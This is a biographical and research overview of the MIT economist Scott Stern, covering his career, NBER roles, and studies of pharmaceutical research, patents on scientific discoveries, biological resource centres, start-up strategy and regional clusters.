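# Scott Stern: career and research of an economist of innovation, and his work on artificial intelligence

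## Education, university posts and NBER roles, 1990 to 2026

Scott Stern is an American economist of innovation and entrepreneurship and the David Sarnoff Professor of Management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Sloan School of Management. He studies how scientific knowledge accumulates, how new firms bring ideas to market, and why both activities cluster in some places. Readers who follow artificial intelligence (AI) are most likely to know him for *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2018). The paper argues that AI may greatly improve the efficiency of the existing economy but may matter even more as a new general-purpose "method of invention", a way of making discoveries in many fields. By then Stern had spent more than twenty years on other subjects, and much of the paper's vocabulary comes from economists who taught him in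 the 1990s.

### Stanford and the dissertation

Stern earned a BA in economics with honours from New York University in 1990 and a PhD in economics from Stanford University in 1996. His CV, MIT Sloan's *Scott Stern* (2019), lists his dissertation as "Product Competition in High-Technology Industries". Timothy Bresnahan was his primary adviser. His other advisers were Nathan Rosenberg, a historian of technology, Manuel Trajtenberg, an economist of innovation, and Frank Wolak, who works on industrial organisation, the study of how firms compete.

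Stern's papers from the same years suggest the questions behind that title. In 1997 he published an article with Bresnahan and Trajtenberg on where the profits from innovation came from in the personal computer market of the late 1980s. A 1996 working paper covered how readily drugs substitute for one another and how that affects the returns from inventing them. Both papers are about how much a firm earns from a better product before rival products draw buyers away. Rosenberg's influence shows in the earliest publication on Stern's CV, a 1995 chapter on synthetic insulin and incentives in university and industrial research, which appeared in a book that Rosenberg co-edited.

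### General-purpose technologies and other ideas

While Stern was a student, two of his four advisers, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, circulated *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992), which became the standard reference on *general-purpose technologies*. The *Journal of Econometrics* published it in 1995. They proposed that a few key technologies drive whole eras of economic growth, and gave as examples the steam engine and the electric motor in the past, and semiconductors and computers in their own time. Such a technology is an input to many industries and has a lot of room to improve. It also makes research and development more productive in those industries, which they call innovational complementarity.

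The electric motor illustrates that last property. A nineteenth-century factory typically ran on one large steam engine, which turned a long overhead shaft connected to the machines by belts. Engineers had to put the machines where the shaft could reach them. Electric motors saved some energy, but the larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the floor to follow the order of the work. People still had to devise the new layouts, and the buildings and machines to go with them, which was slow. Bloom, Lerner and Williams (2021), in *Productivity, Innovation, and Entrepreneurship*, cite an estimate that factories and offices took almost 50 years to absorb electricity fully.

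A better motor raises the return to redesigning a factory, and every redesigned factory enlarges the market for motors, which gives the motor maker more reason to improve them. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg treat this as a sort of increasing returns to scale. But either side may still innovate too little. Suppose an improved motor would cost $10 million to develop and would be worth $30 million to the mills and printing works that use it, but its maker could collect only $8 million of this through higher prices and sales. The maker will not develop it. A mill owner considering a new layout has the same problem, since some of the benefit would go to the motor maker. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that if the two sides deal with each other only through arm's-length sales, there will be "too little, too late" innovation in both. Uncertainty makes this worse, because a mill owner who cannot forecast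 what motors will be like in five years has a reason to put off rebuilding.

The motor maker's problem is one of *appropriability*, which is how far an innovator can capture the value of an innovation. Patents and secrecy can raise it. *Knowledge spillovers* usually lower it, because other people learn from an innovator's work without paying for it, by reading the publications, hiring the staff or taking the product apart. Firms sometimes allow this on purpose. Companies that let their scientists publish "spill a little knowledge to get access to more", Stern told *Nature*, as quoted on his MIT Sloan faculty page. A *research tool* is a material, instrument, dataset or technique that researchers use to make further discoveries, such as a cell line or a strain of laboratory mouse. Such tools matter a great deal where innovation is *cumulative*, meaning that each discovery builds on earlier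 ones and access to the earlier work affects what comes next. The owner of a patented mouse who restricts its use may capture more of its value, but may also prevent discoveries that other laboratories would have made with it. In much of his research on science, Stern tries to find out how large that loss is.

### MIT, Northwestern and MIT again

Stern joined the MIT Sloan faculty as an assistant professor in 1995, a year before finishing the doctorate, and stayed until 2001. Much of Stern's work in those years concerned medicine. Pfizer and MIT's programme on the pharmaceutical industry paid for research with Trajtenberg on how much patients gain from new drugs. Stern also worked with Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson, who later co-wrote the AI paper, on how drug companies organise discovery. With the economist Susan Athey, Stern worked on a method for testing whether two business practices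 are worth more together than apart, which an MIT grant supported in 1996. MIT Sloan's current publication list still shows the article as forthcoming in the *Journal of Organization Design*.

In 2001 Stern moved to the Kellogg School of Management at Northwestern University, near Chicago, as an associate professor. He received tenure in 2004, directed research at the school's biotechnology centre from 2004 to 2008, and became the Joseph and Carole Levy Professor in 2009. Alongside his Kellogg job, he was a visiting fellow at the Brookings Institution, a policy research institute in Washington, in 2001 and a non-resident senior fellow there until 2003. Brookings published his 2004 book on biological resource centres, which store and distribute living materials for research.

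Stern returned to MIT in 2009, the date given in short biographies, but his CV at MIT Sloan lists 2009–10 as a visiting professorship, which overlapped with his Levy chair at Kellogg. His permanent appointment began in 2010, as School of Management Distinguished Professor, and he took the Sarnoff chair in 2013. From 2010 to 2016 he also chaired the school's group for technological innovation, entrepreneurship and strategic management, though *Scott Stern*, the biography at MIT's entrepreneurship centre, still lists him as chair. He was a consulting researcher at Microsoft Research from 2012 to 2014 and held visiting professorships at Harvard Business School and Copenhagen Business School in 2017.

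The CV dates from January 2019, and his main post has not changed since. In May 2026, MIT Sloan's *Scott Stern, MAD Faculty Advisory Council Member, wins Seegal Faculty Prize* (2026) still referred to him as the David Sarnoff Professor.

By 2019 Stern had been an adviser on 16 completed doctoral theses and a committee member for 20 more. Several of the students became his co-authors, including Jorge Guzman on start-ups, Jeffrey Furman on the institutions of science and Mercedes Delgado on regional economies.

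### The National Bureau of Economic Research

Stern's other institutional base is the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private nonprofit founded in 1920 and headquartered in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It is a network of more than 1,900 academic economists, who keep their university jobs and meet several times a year to discuss new research. The NBER issues roughly 1,200 working papers a year, before peer review, and does not allow them to contain policy recommendations. Martin Feldstein built the network. He took over in 1977, when the NBER had about 30 researchers, and left it with nearly 1,000 research associates, according to the NBER.

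The NBER appoints untenured scholars as faculty research fellows and tenured ones as research associates. Stern became a fellow in 1996 and an associate in 2004, the year he received tenure at Kellogg. He now belongs to three NBER research programmes: industrial organisation, the economics of aging, and productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship. The last began in 1978 as the productivity programme, and Bloom and colleagues name Zvi Griliches as its first director. Griliches had written about the "invention of a method of invention", a phrase Stern and his co-authors later applied to AI.

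Most of Stern's work for the NBER went into its innovation policy group, which he founded with Adam Jaffe of Brandeis University and Josh Lerner of Harvard Business School and directed from 1999. The group held an annual conference in Washington and published the papers in a yearly volume, *Innovation Policy and the Economy*. Stern co-edited the series from 2001, at first with Jaffe and Lerner, as in *Innovation Policy and the Economy, Volume 2*, and later with Lerner alone. From 2004, grants from the Ewing Marion Kauffman Foundation, which supports research on entrepreneurship, helped pay for the conference and volume. The five-year grant in place in 2019 was worth more than $2 million.

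*Innovation Policy and the Economy* reached its twentieth volume (Lerner and Stern, 2019) and was then renamed *Entrepreneurship and Innovation Policy and the Economy*. The first volume of the new series came out of an online meeting in April 2021. Lerner and Stern, who wrote its introduction, wanted to tell policymakers about current research and show researchers which questions policymakers thought important. In one chapter, John Haltiwanger used new census data to show that business formation in the United States fell briefly and then surged from June 2020, when many people had expected the pandemic to depress it. Another chapter argued that research funders are biased against novel proposals, partly because they judge projects one at a time and not as a portfolio. Jones and Lerner (2022) edited the second volume, so Stern's part in editing the series seems to have ended with the first.

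He gave up the group itself at about the same time, and the economists Benjamin Jones and Heidi Williams succeeded him. The NBER announced the change in *Benjamin Jones, Heidi Williams to Lead Innovation Policy Working Group*, and its current page for the group lists the same two names. The handover had happened by June 2021, when Bloom and colleagues were already calling Williams a co-director. NNCTA's *Scott Stern*, a biography from another organisation that he has worked with, also gives 2021 as the end of his directorship, and Williams's CV, Brookings' *Heidi L. Williams*, lists her and Jones as co-directors from that year. MIT Sloan still describes Stern as the director, but that description is out of date.

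The succession was gradual. Jones and Williams had organised the group's summer meeting with Stern every year from 2014 to 2019, and Jaffe took Stern's place among the organisers in 2020. Stern remains an NBER research associate, with NBER grants for work on entrepreneurship and on innovation policy for particular places. With Andrews, Chatterji and Lerner, he also edited the NBER volume *The Role of Innovation and Entrepreneurship in Economic Growth* (2022), which collects papers from a January 2020 conference.

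### Prizes and public service

In 2005 Stern received the Kauffman Prize Medal for Distinguished Research in Entrepreneurship, from the same foundation that was supporting the NBER conference.

He has also served on several committees of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. The first, from 2003 to 2005, considered the future of supercomputing. Later ones dealt with copyright in the digital era and with ARPA-E, the federal agency that funds high-risk energy research. In 2018 he joined the Academies' standing board on science, technology and economic policy.

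At MIT, Stern became faculty director of the Regional Entrepreneurship Acceleration Program in 2012 and of the Trust Center for MIT Entrepreneurship in 2017. He held both posts in January 2019. MIT Sloan now credits him with co-founding the regional programme but does not mention either directorship, so it is unclear whether he still holds either post.

His more recent honours are mostly for teaching. He won an award for innovation in entrepreneurship teaching in 2021 and shared the Jamieson Prize with his colleague Renée Gosline in 2024. In May 2026 he won the Samuel M. Seegal Faculty Prize, which MIT Sloan shares with the School of Engineering. Every other year, an MIT committee chooses a professor "who inspires students in pursuing and achieving excellence", according to MIT Sloan.

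## Research on how science builds on earlier science, 1995 to 2016

Stern's research on science began with drug companies. In the late 1990s he wrote several papers with Cockburn and Henderson on how large pharmaceutical firms changed the way they looked for new medicines, and why some took so long to do it.

### How drug companies took up science

Until the late 1970s drug companies relied mostly on "random" search, testing new compounds on animals and keeping the ones that had a useful effect, often without knowing how they worked. The label is a bit unfair, since many of these firms had employed well-trained scientists since the 1950s. *Science-driven drug discovery* then spread as public knowledge of biology grew. Researchers began with the mechanism of a disease and looked for a compound that would act on it. A company that works this way has to keep up with university science, and Stern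 and his co-authors thought it could do so fully only if its scientists published and took part in the wider research community. As late as 1991 some managers disagreed. One asked, "Why should I let my people publish?" and thought the time would be better spent looking for drugs.

Earlier studies had found that firms using the new approach were significantly more productive. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe doubted the kind of reasoning that would attribute such success to managers' foresight, and compared scholars of business strategy to touts at a racetrack. If firms start with different resources and the world then changes, some will be well placed by luck, and scholars will credit their managers with foresight.

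Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2000), in *Untangling the Origins of Competitive Advantage*, took that criticism seriously enough to test it. They used interviews at ten firms and public records on 16 large ones. Their preferred measure of adoption was the share of people named on a firm's patents who also published a paper within two years of the patent application. It averaged 54% in 1981 and 80% in 1993, and the differences between firms narrowed. They then fitted an equation of this form, with an added control for the firm's sales:

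$$y_t = \alpha + \beta t + \gamma y_0 + \delta y_0 t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is a firm's level of adoption in year $t$ and $y_0$ is its level just before the period began. A positive $\gamma$ means that firms that started ahead tended to be ahead later, and a negative $\delta$ means that this advantage shrank over time. They found a positive $\gamma$ and a negative $\delta$ on all four of their measures. On the preferred measure, the estimates imply that the effect of a firm's starting position took about twelve years to disappear. On a simple count of papers, about half of the effect remained after ten years. In an earlier paper from the same project, *The Diffusion of Science-Driven Drug Discovery*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern had also found that the effect lasted more than ten years.

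So Stinchcombe was partly right, but the laggards did move fastest, which is hard to explain by luck alone. Levels of adoption were also higher in firms that earned more of their sales from heart drugs, where the new techniques looked most promising, and lower in firms far from the centres of public science. Cockburn and colleagues found no clear effect of having a chief executive with a scientific background, although people in the industry often credit the change to a leader with vision. Only 6.5% of their observations had such a chief executive, so this was a weak test.

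The main difficulty is that a good starting position may have come from good judgement. Merck and Lilly had made large commitments to pure research decades earlier, when other firms held back. Stern and his co-authors acknowledged that data beginning around 1980 cannot separate such foresight from luck.

### What scientists give up in order to publish

Companies might let their scientists publish because it helps them find drugs. They might also do it because scientists like it and will accept lower pay in return. Stern tried to tell these apart in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), whose model Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, sets out in notes for an MIT course. In the model, a job at a science-oriented firm differs in pay from a job elsewhere by

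$$\gamma(\varphi\beta - \alpha)$$

where $\gamma$ is the scientist's ability, $\beta$ is what the firm gains from its openness per unit of ability, $\varphi$ is the share of this gain that the scientist can win in bargaining, and $\alpha$ is how much the scientist values the openness. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\varphi\beta$, open firms pay less.

Comparing salaries across scientists can hide what they give up to publish, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. For example, a star might be offered $100,000 by a secretive firm and $80,000 by one that allows publishing, while an average scientist is offered $75,000 and $60,000. Each would give up 20% to publish. But if the star takes the open job and the average scientist takes the secretive one, a survey of their salaries will show the open firm paying more.

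Stern avoided this by comparing offers made to the same person. He surveyed biologists who were finishing a first postdoctoral post at a leading university or medical centre, and collected data on 164 job offers from the 66 who had received more than one. The survey asked whether each employer allowed scientists to publish, how strongly it rewarded publishing, and whether the scientist could continue an existing project. Across the whole sample, science-oriented employers offered slightly higher salaries, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Stern compared each person's offers only with one another, science-oriented employers offered about 20% less. The pattern was similar when he left out academic jobs.

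The design is clever, but 66 people is a small group, and employers that allow publishing may differ from others in ways the survey missed. Williams also points out that the scientists may have accepted lower salaries as an investment in their next job rather than for enjoyment, since a list of publications shows other employers how good a scientist is.

Later evidence suggests that the taste for publishing is far from universal. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering. Some would not give up publishing for almost any salary, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. Candidates from top institutions wanted more pay to give it up. Stern's biologists came from such institutions, so his 20% figure is probably too high for industrial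 scientists in general.

### Patents on published discoveries

Stern's main collaborator on the economics of science has been Fiona Murray of MIT Sloan, who has a PhD in applied sciences and has studied the content of biotechnology research in detail. Much of their joint work is about what happens when someone owns a discovery that other scientists want to use.

Their standard example is the Oncomouse. In 1984 the Harvard geneticist Philip Leder and a postdoctoral researcher, Tim Stewart, published a paper on a mouse they had made highly prone to cancer by inserting a cancer gene into the embryo. The mouse was useful for understanding the disease and testing treatments. In 1988 the US patent office granted a broad patent on it, the first on a living mammal. DuPont, which held the licence from Harvard, enforced the patent aggressively. It demanded "reach-through" rights, or claims on what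 other people discover with the tool, and wanted to review publications based on work with the mouse.

In 1998 the legal scholars Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg warned that patents could create an *anti-commons* in biomedical research. If many owners each hold rights over a piece of knowledge, a scientist who needs several pieces may find it too costly to get permission for all of them. Others argued that patents help people trade knowledge they would otherwise keep secret. The evidence for the anti-commons was mostly anecdotal until Murray and Stern (2005), in *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?*, found a way to measure the effect.

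Murray and Stern searched for US patents on the discoveries reported in all 340 research articles that *Nature Biotechnology* published from 1997 to 1999, and found them for 169 articles. These articles received about ten citations a year on average and the rest about nine, but this difference is weak evidence about the effect of patents because the two groups differed in other ways. For example, the patented articles more often had American authors, who drew more citations anyway.

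The patent office granted the patents on average about three years after the articles were published, and for most of this period it kept applications secret until it granted them. Many readers would therefore not have known that a patent was coming. The delay let Murray and Stern track citations to the same article before and after its patent was granted. They used the unpatented articles to estimate how citations normally change as an article ages. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences* because it subtracts the change in one group from the change in another over the same period.

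Citations fell by 9% to 17% after the grant, depending on the specification. The 9% estimate comes from the strictest specification, which compares each article only with itself. By the fourth year after the grant, the decline had grown to more than 25%. Murray and Stern interpret the main estimates to mean that between one in eleven and one in six follow-on researchers dropped a project. In the published article, Murray and Stern (2007) report a decline of about 10% to 20%.

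The details support parts of the anti-commons argument. Citations fell more when the patent referred to many earlier patents, in which case a scientist might need several permissions. They fell clearly for articles by university and government scientists but not for articles with an author from industry, perhaps because readers already expect companies to patent. But they fell no more for patents on research tools than for other patents, although tools are the main concern of people who worry about the anti-commons.

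Patented articles might have lost citations faster than others even without the patents, so Murray and Stern checked for this in two ways. A patent lawyer looked at 34 of the unpatented articles and judged that 27 described something clearly patentable, so the two groups were fairly alike. When they compared early grants with late ones among the patented articles alone, they found a similar fall in citations. A missing citation could mean that a scientist abandoned a project, or that they did the work but left out a reference that could attract a patent owner's attention. Citations also don't measure whether patents brought benefits elsewhere, such as more investment in turning discoveries into drugs, so the study does not settle whether patents on science are a good idea, as Murray and Stern acknowledged. They returned to the subject in *When Ideas Are Not Free* (2007), a chapter for the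 policy series that Stern co-edited.

Some patent lawyers were unimpressed by the paper. Noonan (2009) argued on the blog Patent Docs that the anti-commons rarely affects academic scientists, and treated the paper as further evidence of the idea's "paucity". His position is closer to the paper's than it sounds, since even the larger estimate implies that five in six researchers carry on as before. Other legal scholarship has found that many academics either do not know which patents they might be infringing or do not care, and that they have more trouble getting materials and data than with patents. Stern's next two studies are about access of this kind.

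### Public collections of living materials

Jeffrey Furman, Stern's former student, had been a research assistant on the drug-industry work and helped Murray and Stern obtain their citation data. He and Stern studied the biological resource centres that were the subject of Stern's 2004 book. A scientist who reads about a new cell line in a journal still needs a sample of it, and needs to know that the sample is the right one. Its discoverer may have moved, retired or lost interest in sending out samples. A resource centre can supply the sample and certify what it is. Furman and Stern (2007) argue in *A Penny for your Quotes?* that without such access, researchers must redo work that others have already done.

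Their main paper, *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants* (2011), examines whether a centre increases the use of a discovery. Simply comparing citations to papers whose materials are in a public collection with citations to other papers would not show this. Scientists are more likely to deposit a cell line that many people want, and a paper about such a line would have attracted more citations anyway. Even if the papers with deposited materials received 20 citations a year and the others 10, the centre may have had nothing to do with the difference.

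Furman and Stern needed materials that had entered a centre for reasons other than their scientific promise, so they used materials that had moved between institutions because of outside events. If a laboratory loses its funding, for instance, its whole collection may go to a public centre, including lines that nobody has asked about for years. The timing then depends on the laboratory's budget and has little to do with how promising any particular line is.

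Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the papers linked to a collection each received 10 citations a year before the move and 9 a year afterwards. Suppose also that similar papers, whose materials stayed where they were, fell from 10 citations to 6 over the same years because papers lose readers as they age. The linked papers would probably have fallen to 6 as well, so the move raised their citations by half. Comparing the same papers before and after the move controls for the quality of the material, and comparing them with similar papers controls for ageing.

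Furman and Stern found that citations rose once materials were in the centre, and concluded that an effective institution increases the influence of individual discoveries. Stern told MIT News that wider access "reduces the cost, and increases the precision and clarity, of the next generation" of results.

The method still assumes that citations to the two sets of papers would otherwise have changed in the same way as the papers aged. If a centre took over a collection just as its field was becoming fashionable, citations would have risen anyway. A public catalogue that lists the original paper may also remind users to cite it, adding citations but no research. I expect such reminders to explain at most part of the increase, since a laboratory that could not get the cells before could not have done the experiment.

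### Engineered mice

Furman and Stern measured how much later research drew on a discovery. Stern, Murray and three other economists then asked whether easier access also changes the kind of research people do.

Two of those economists, Philippe Aghion and Mathias Dewatripont, had already written a model with Jeremy Stein in which Stern's wage estimate is central. As Williams explains it, universities can pay scientists less because they let them choose their own projects, while firms pay more and direct the work. Suppose a drug will be worth $10 billion if ten stages of research all succeed, and each stage has an even chance of success. Success at the last stage is worth the full $10 billion, so it makes sense to pay scientists well and direct them. Success at the first stage is worth only about $20 million, before the cost of the remaining stages, so it may be better to save on wages and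 let scientists choose their own projects.

The mouse study applies this concern with control to research tools. In *Économie de la science*, a lecture at the Collège de France, Aghion (2016) contrasts two views of openness. On the *appropriability* view, a line of research pays only when somebody completes the applied stage, so giving away early results may leave too little reward for starting. On the *control rights* view, it matters more who decides what happens next. An owner tends to favour profitable uses, while open access lets scientists try things the owner would not have thought of or approved.

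In the late 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements that made certain genetically engineered mice cheaper for academics to use, but the agreements did not cover other engineered mice. In *Of Mice and Academics*, Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues (2016) linked both kinds of mice to the papers that first described them, and compared how research building on those papers changed after the agreements.

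Follow-on research increased significantly for the mice that had become easier to use. In the working-paper version, Murray, Aghion and colleagues attribute the increase to a substantial rise in the exploration of more diverse research paths. The published article also reports that new researchers entered the field. Aghion and colleagues found no fall in the number of new mice created, although the appropriability view implies there should have been one, because creators could now capture less of the value.

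That last result may not carry over to companies. Academics who make a new mouse get much of their reward from publishing it, and wider use brings them more recognition. A firm that makes its money by selling or licensing mice might well make fewer. The comparison also assumes that research on the two groups of mice would have developed in the same way without the agreements, which nobody can check directly.

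Even so, the mouse study detects a harm that a citation count would miss. Ten papers from one laboratory pursuing a single idea add as many citations as ten papers from ten laboratories with different ideas, but the second set is more likely to turn up something nobody was looking for. Together with the work on patents and cell collections, the mouse study suggests that whoever controls a research tool influences both how much research other scientists do with it and which questions they try to answer.

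## Research on start-ups and regions, 1999 to 2026

A young company with a new technology often has to show it to a larger company that could copy it. Stern has worked on this problem since the late 1990s with Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto who earned his doctorate at Stanford at about the same time as Stern did. Their first joint article, in 1996, was about the productivity of cities in the late nineteenth century.

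### Whether to compete or cooperate

Most start-ups have no factory, sales force or experience with regulators. Economists call these *complementary assets*, because an invention earns little without them. Established firms, or *incumbents*, already have them, so a start-up may do better to license its technology to an incumbent, form a partnership with one or sell itself to one. Gans and Stern call this trade the *market for ideas*. In *The Product Market and the Market for "Ideas"* (2003), they pointed out that its main problem is that the incumbents with the most useful assets are usually also best placed to copy the invention.

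Buyers will not pay for an idea before they have seen it, but after seeing it they may be able to use it without paying. Belleflamme (2012), in *Commercialization strategies for start-ups*, illustrates this problem with the inventor Robert Kearns, who tried to sell Ford and Chrysler a patented intermittent windscreen wiper in the 1960s. The talks broke down, and a few years later both companies were making almost identical wipers. Kearns sued, spent nearly 15 years and more than $10 million on the litigation, and eventually got $10 million from Ford and $30 million from Chrysler.

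Gans and Stern's advice depends on whether a start-up can stop incumbents from copying its technology and whether it needs their assets to sell the technology.

| Can it prevent copying? | Does it need incumbents' assets? | What it should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | License or partner ("ideas factory") | Genentech licensed its method of making human insulin to Eli Lilly |
| Yes | No | Either, from a strong position ("greenfield competition") | Google ran its own search site and also supplied searches to Yahoo |
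| No | Yes | Deal with an incumbent known for treating inventors fairly ("reputation-based ideas trading") | Cisco bought dozens of start-ups in the 1990s |
| No | No | Enter the market quickly and quietly ("attacker's advantage") | New firms brought out smaller hard disk drives in the 1980s |

Genentech would have needed years to build the factories and sales force that Lilly already had, and Genentech's patents made it fairly safe to talk to Lilly. Kearns had a patent too, but it was so slow and costly to enforce that he belonged in the third row, where a start-up has to rely on the buyer's concern for future deals. If Cisco had cheated one founder, other founders would have taken their companies elsewhere.

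In *When Does Start-Up Innovation Spur the Gale of Creative Destruction?* (2000; journal version 2002), Gans, Hsu and Stern studied more than 100 start-ups to test when they compete with incumbents and when they cooperate. The "gale" is Joseph Schumpeter's term for new firms and products sweeping away old ones. It is common in electronics, where start-ups often compete with incumbents, and less common in pharmaceuticals, where they tend to cooperate. Gans and colleagues found that start-ups were more likely to cooperate if they controlled their intellectual property, if the specialised assets they needed were relatively costly to acquire, and if they had venture capital backing. They think venture capitalists make bargaining cheaper.

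They concluded from this that a better market for ideas could leave incumbents stronger. Customers gain when a start-up challenges an incumbent, but the start-up may do so only because it could not get a safe deal.

A survey like this leaves the direction of cause uncertain, since founders who already plan to license have more reason to patent. Gans, Hsu and Stern got closer to an answer in *The Impact of Uncertain IP Rights on the Market for Ideas* (2008) by using the timing of patents, much as Stern had done with Murray. A patent office tells applicants which claims it will allow before it formally grants a patent. If the market for ideas worked perfectly, this news would not change when firms signed licences, because both sides could agree on a price that reflected the uncertainty. Some start-ups licensed before the allowance, but the rate of new deals rose significantly after it. The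 increase was larger for technologies that stay useful for a long time and for those without other protection, such as copyright.

*Is there a market for ideas?* (Gans and Stern, 2010) examines why ideas are so rarely traded on anything like an open exchange. It starts from the economist Alvin Roth's conditions for a working market: enough buyers and sellers, enough time to consider offers, and safety for those who take part. Ideas meet these conditions poorly. For example, an inventor who wants competing bids has to show the idea to several companies, any of which might copy it. Roth also studies trades that people find repugnant, such as the sale of kidneys, and Gans and Stern saw something similar in scientists' belief that knowledge should be free. Roth (2009), in *market for ideas*, called the paper "admirable intellectual arbitrage".

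### How a founder should choose

Ching, Gans and Stern (2018), in *Control Versus Execution*, treat protection as partly the founder's choice, whereas the 2003 framework treats it as a property of the technology. Founders can spend their first year securing patents, which delays the product, or they can go straight to customers and try to stay ahead of imitators. Effort on one makes the other less worthwhile. Ching and colleagues trace the problem to what they call "Rosenbergian" uncertainty, after Stern's former adviser Nathan Rosenberg, which means that people may not yet know what an invention is good for even when it works.

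Gans and Stern then worked with Erin Scott, who teaches entrepreneurship at MIT Sloan, to turn this research into advice. In their 2018 *Harvard Business Review* article, *Strategy for Start-Ups*, they combined the choice between control and execution with the older one between competing and cooperating, which gives four strategies. For example, a start-up with a cheap sensor that detects spoiled food could patent the sensor and license it to refrigerator makers, or become a reliable supplier to supermarkets without relying much on patents. It could also compete, either by selling quickly to small shops that the big equipment firms ignore, or by building a new food-tracking system that it controls and others have to join. Each plan needs different staff, investors and customers, so a small firm cannot pursue them all.

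Their rule, "test two, choose one", is to find at least two strategies that could work before committing to one. A founder who has examined only one workable plan may mistake it for the best. In *Foundations of Entrepreneurial Strategy*, Gans, Stern and Jane Wu explain why more research will not always show which plan is best. Interviews and small trials can eliminate bad plans cheaply, but they are too imprecise to rank the good ones. To learn more, the founder has to hire people and sign contracts, which makes it harder to return to the other plan. Founders can then reasonably choose the plan they believe in most.

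This is sensible advice, though the number two is hard to defend as more than a rule of thumb. A founder with money for only one proper trial may learn more from it than from two poor ones. Stern's MIT course on entrepreneurial strategy and his textbook with Gans and Scott, *Entrepreneurship: Choice and Strategy*, both cover the approach.

The three also edited *Bayesian Entrepreneurship* (2026) with Ajay Agrawal, Arnoldo Camuffo and Alfonso Gambardella. MIT Sloan lists two chapters by Stern in it, including "Homo Entrepreneurus", written with Gambardella. "Bayesian" refers to a rule from probability theory for updating a belief in light of new evidence. Treating founders as Bayesians means assuming they start with some confidence in an idea, look for evidence, and adjust their confidence as much as the evidence warrants.

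For example, suppose a founder thinks there is a 20% chance that restaurants will pay for a new scheduling app. The founder offers it to a few restaurants. If the market is real, this trial has a 60% chance of succeeding, and if it is not, a 15% chance. After a success, the founder's confidence should be

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.15} = 50\%$$

After a failure it should fall to about 11%. An investor who started at 5% would reach only 17% after seeing the same successful trial. The founder and the investor can therefore reasonably disagree, even sharply, and the founder may have to go ahead without the investor.

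Some of the best evidence that such thinking helps comes from an experiment by Camuffo, Gambardella and two colleagues, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020). They gave 116 Italian start-ups ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market. Half of the firms also learned to state a theory of why their idea should work and to test it rigorously. Over about a year, those firms performed better and were more likely to switch to a different idea. The experiment tested the training, so it does not show that founders calculate like the one in the example, and few probably do.

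### Countries and clusters

Stern's work on places began with Michael Porter of Harvard Business School, known for studying how firms and nations compete. In 1999 they wrote a report on American innovation for the Council on Competitiveness, a US business and policy group. Their main academic paper on the subject, written with Jeffrey Furman, is *The Determinants of National Innovative Capacity* (2002). It defines *national innovative capacity* as a country's ability to produce and commercialise a flow of innovative technology over the long term.

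Furman, Porter and Stern used data on 17 advanced economies from 1973 to 1996. They measured innovation by counting the patents that inventors from each country obtained in the United States, on the reasoning that people rarely pay for a foreign patent on something trivial. They based their estimates on an equation from the theory of economic growth:

$$\dot{A} = \delta(X, Y, Z)\, H^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

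The flow of new ideas $\dot{A}$ depends on the number of researchers $H$, their productivity $\delta$, and the existing stock of knowledge $A$. Porter and Stern extended this model by making $\delta$ depend on national policies and institutions $X$, conditions in the country's industrial clusters $Y$, and the links between the two, $Z$, such as universities that work with industry.

A few factors explained most of the variation in patenting. Spending and the number of researchers mattered a lot, as did patent protection, openness to trade, the share of research funded by companies and the share performed by universities. The weaker countries had also been catching up with the leaders. Because the study covers only 17 countries, whose policies tend to change together, it cannot show how many patents a particular reform would produce. Porter and Stern nevertheless built an index from the idea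 and used it to rank countries in the World Economic Forum's competitiveness reports from 2001 to 2003.

A *cluster* is a geographic concentration of related industries and supporting institutions, such as the drug, medical device and laboratory equipment firms around Boston. Stern studied clusters with Porter and Mercedes Delgado, an economist whose doctoral work he had advised. They drew on the US Cluster Mapping Project, which sorts American industries into clusters and measures how strong each cluster is in each region. Stern was MIT's lead investigator for the project, which the Department of Commerce supported from 2010 to 2015. In a 2015 article, they grouped the industries by how often they locate together, how much they buy from one another and whether they employ people in the same occupations.

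The obvious objection to cluster research is that growth may produce clusters. If a region has a good port or a great university, many kinds of firms will grow there, and an economist who later finds them side by side may credit their closeness for the growth. Delgado, Porter and Stern dealt with part of this in *Clusters, Convergence, and Economic Performance* (2014). In simplified form, they estimated

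$$\ln\frac{E_{2005}}{E_{1990}} = \alpha + \delta \ln E_{1990} + \beta \ln C_{1990}$$

where $E$ is employment in one industry in one region and $C$ is the strength of the *other* industries in its cluster at the start. Leaving the industry out of its own cluster measure keeps its size from appearing on both sides of the comparison. They found a negative $\delta$, because industries that are already large in a region tend to grow more slowly there, and a positive $\beta$. An industry surrounded by related industries in 1990 added more jobs over the next 15 years, and its wages and patenting grew faster too. In *Clusters and Entrepreneurship* (2010), the same three had found that strong clusters also had faster growth in new businesses, which were more likely to survive.

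Because the estimates start from 1990 conditions, later growth cannot have caused the cluster. But the port or university was already there in 1990, and could explain both the early cluster and the later growth if it helps all the related industries. The estimates are good evidence that clusters predict growth, but weaker evidence that a government can get growth by creating one. In 2001 Bresnahan, Stern's primary adviser, had worked with Gambardella and AnnaLee Saxenian to compare new high-tech regions. They concluded that what starts a cluster is often different from what keeps it going. Getting a cluster under way takes skilled workers, capable managers and a market to sell to, but after that firms benefit from their neighbours almost automatically.

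Stern made a similar point in remarks to the Korean outlet MTN in 2026. According to MIT Sloan's summary, he said that two decades of research had shown that clusters affect start-ups, innovation and regional performance. But gathering companies in one place brings benefits only when people move between the firms, and when the firms share technology and infrastructure and buy from one another.

Stern co-founded the MIT Regional Entrepreneurship Acceleration Program. Regions send teams of entrepreneurs, investors, company managers, academics and officials to the program, where they meet over about two years to plan how to support fast-growing local firms.

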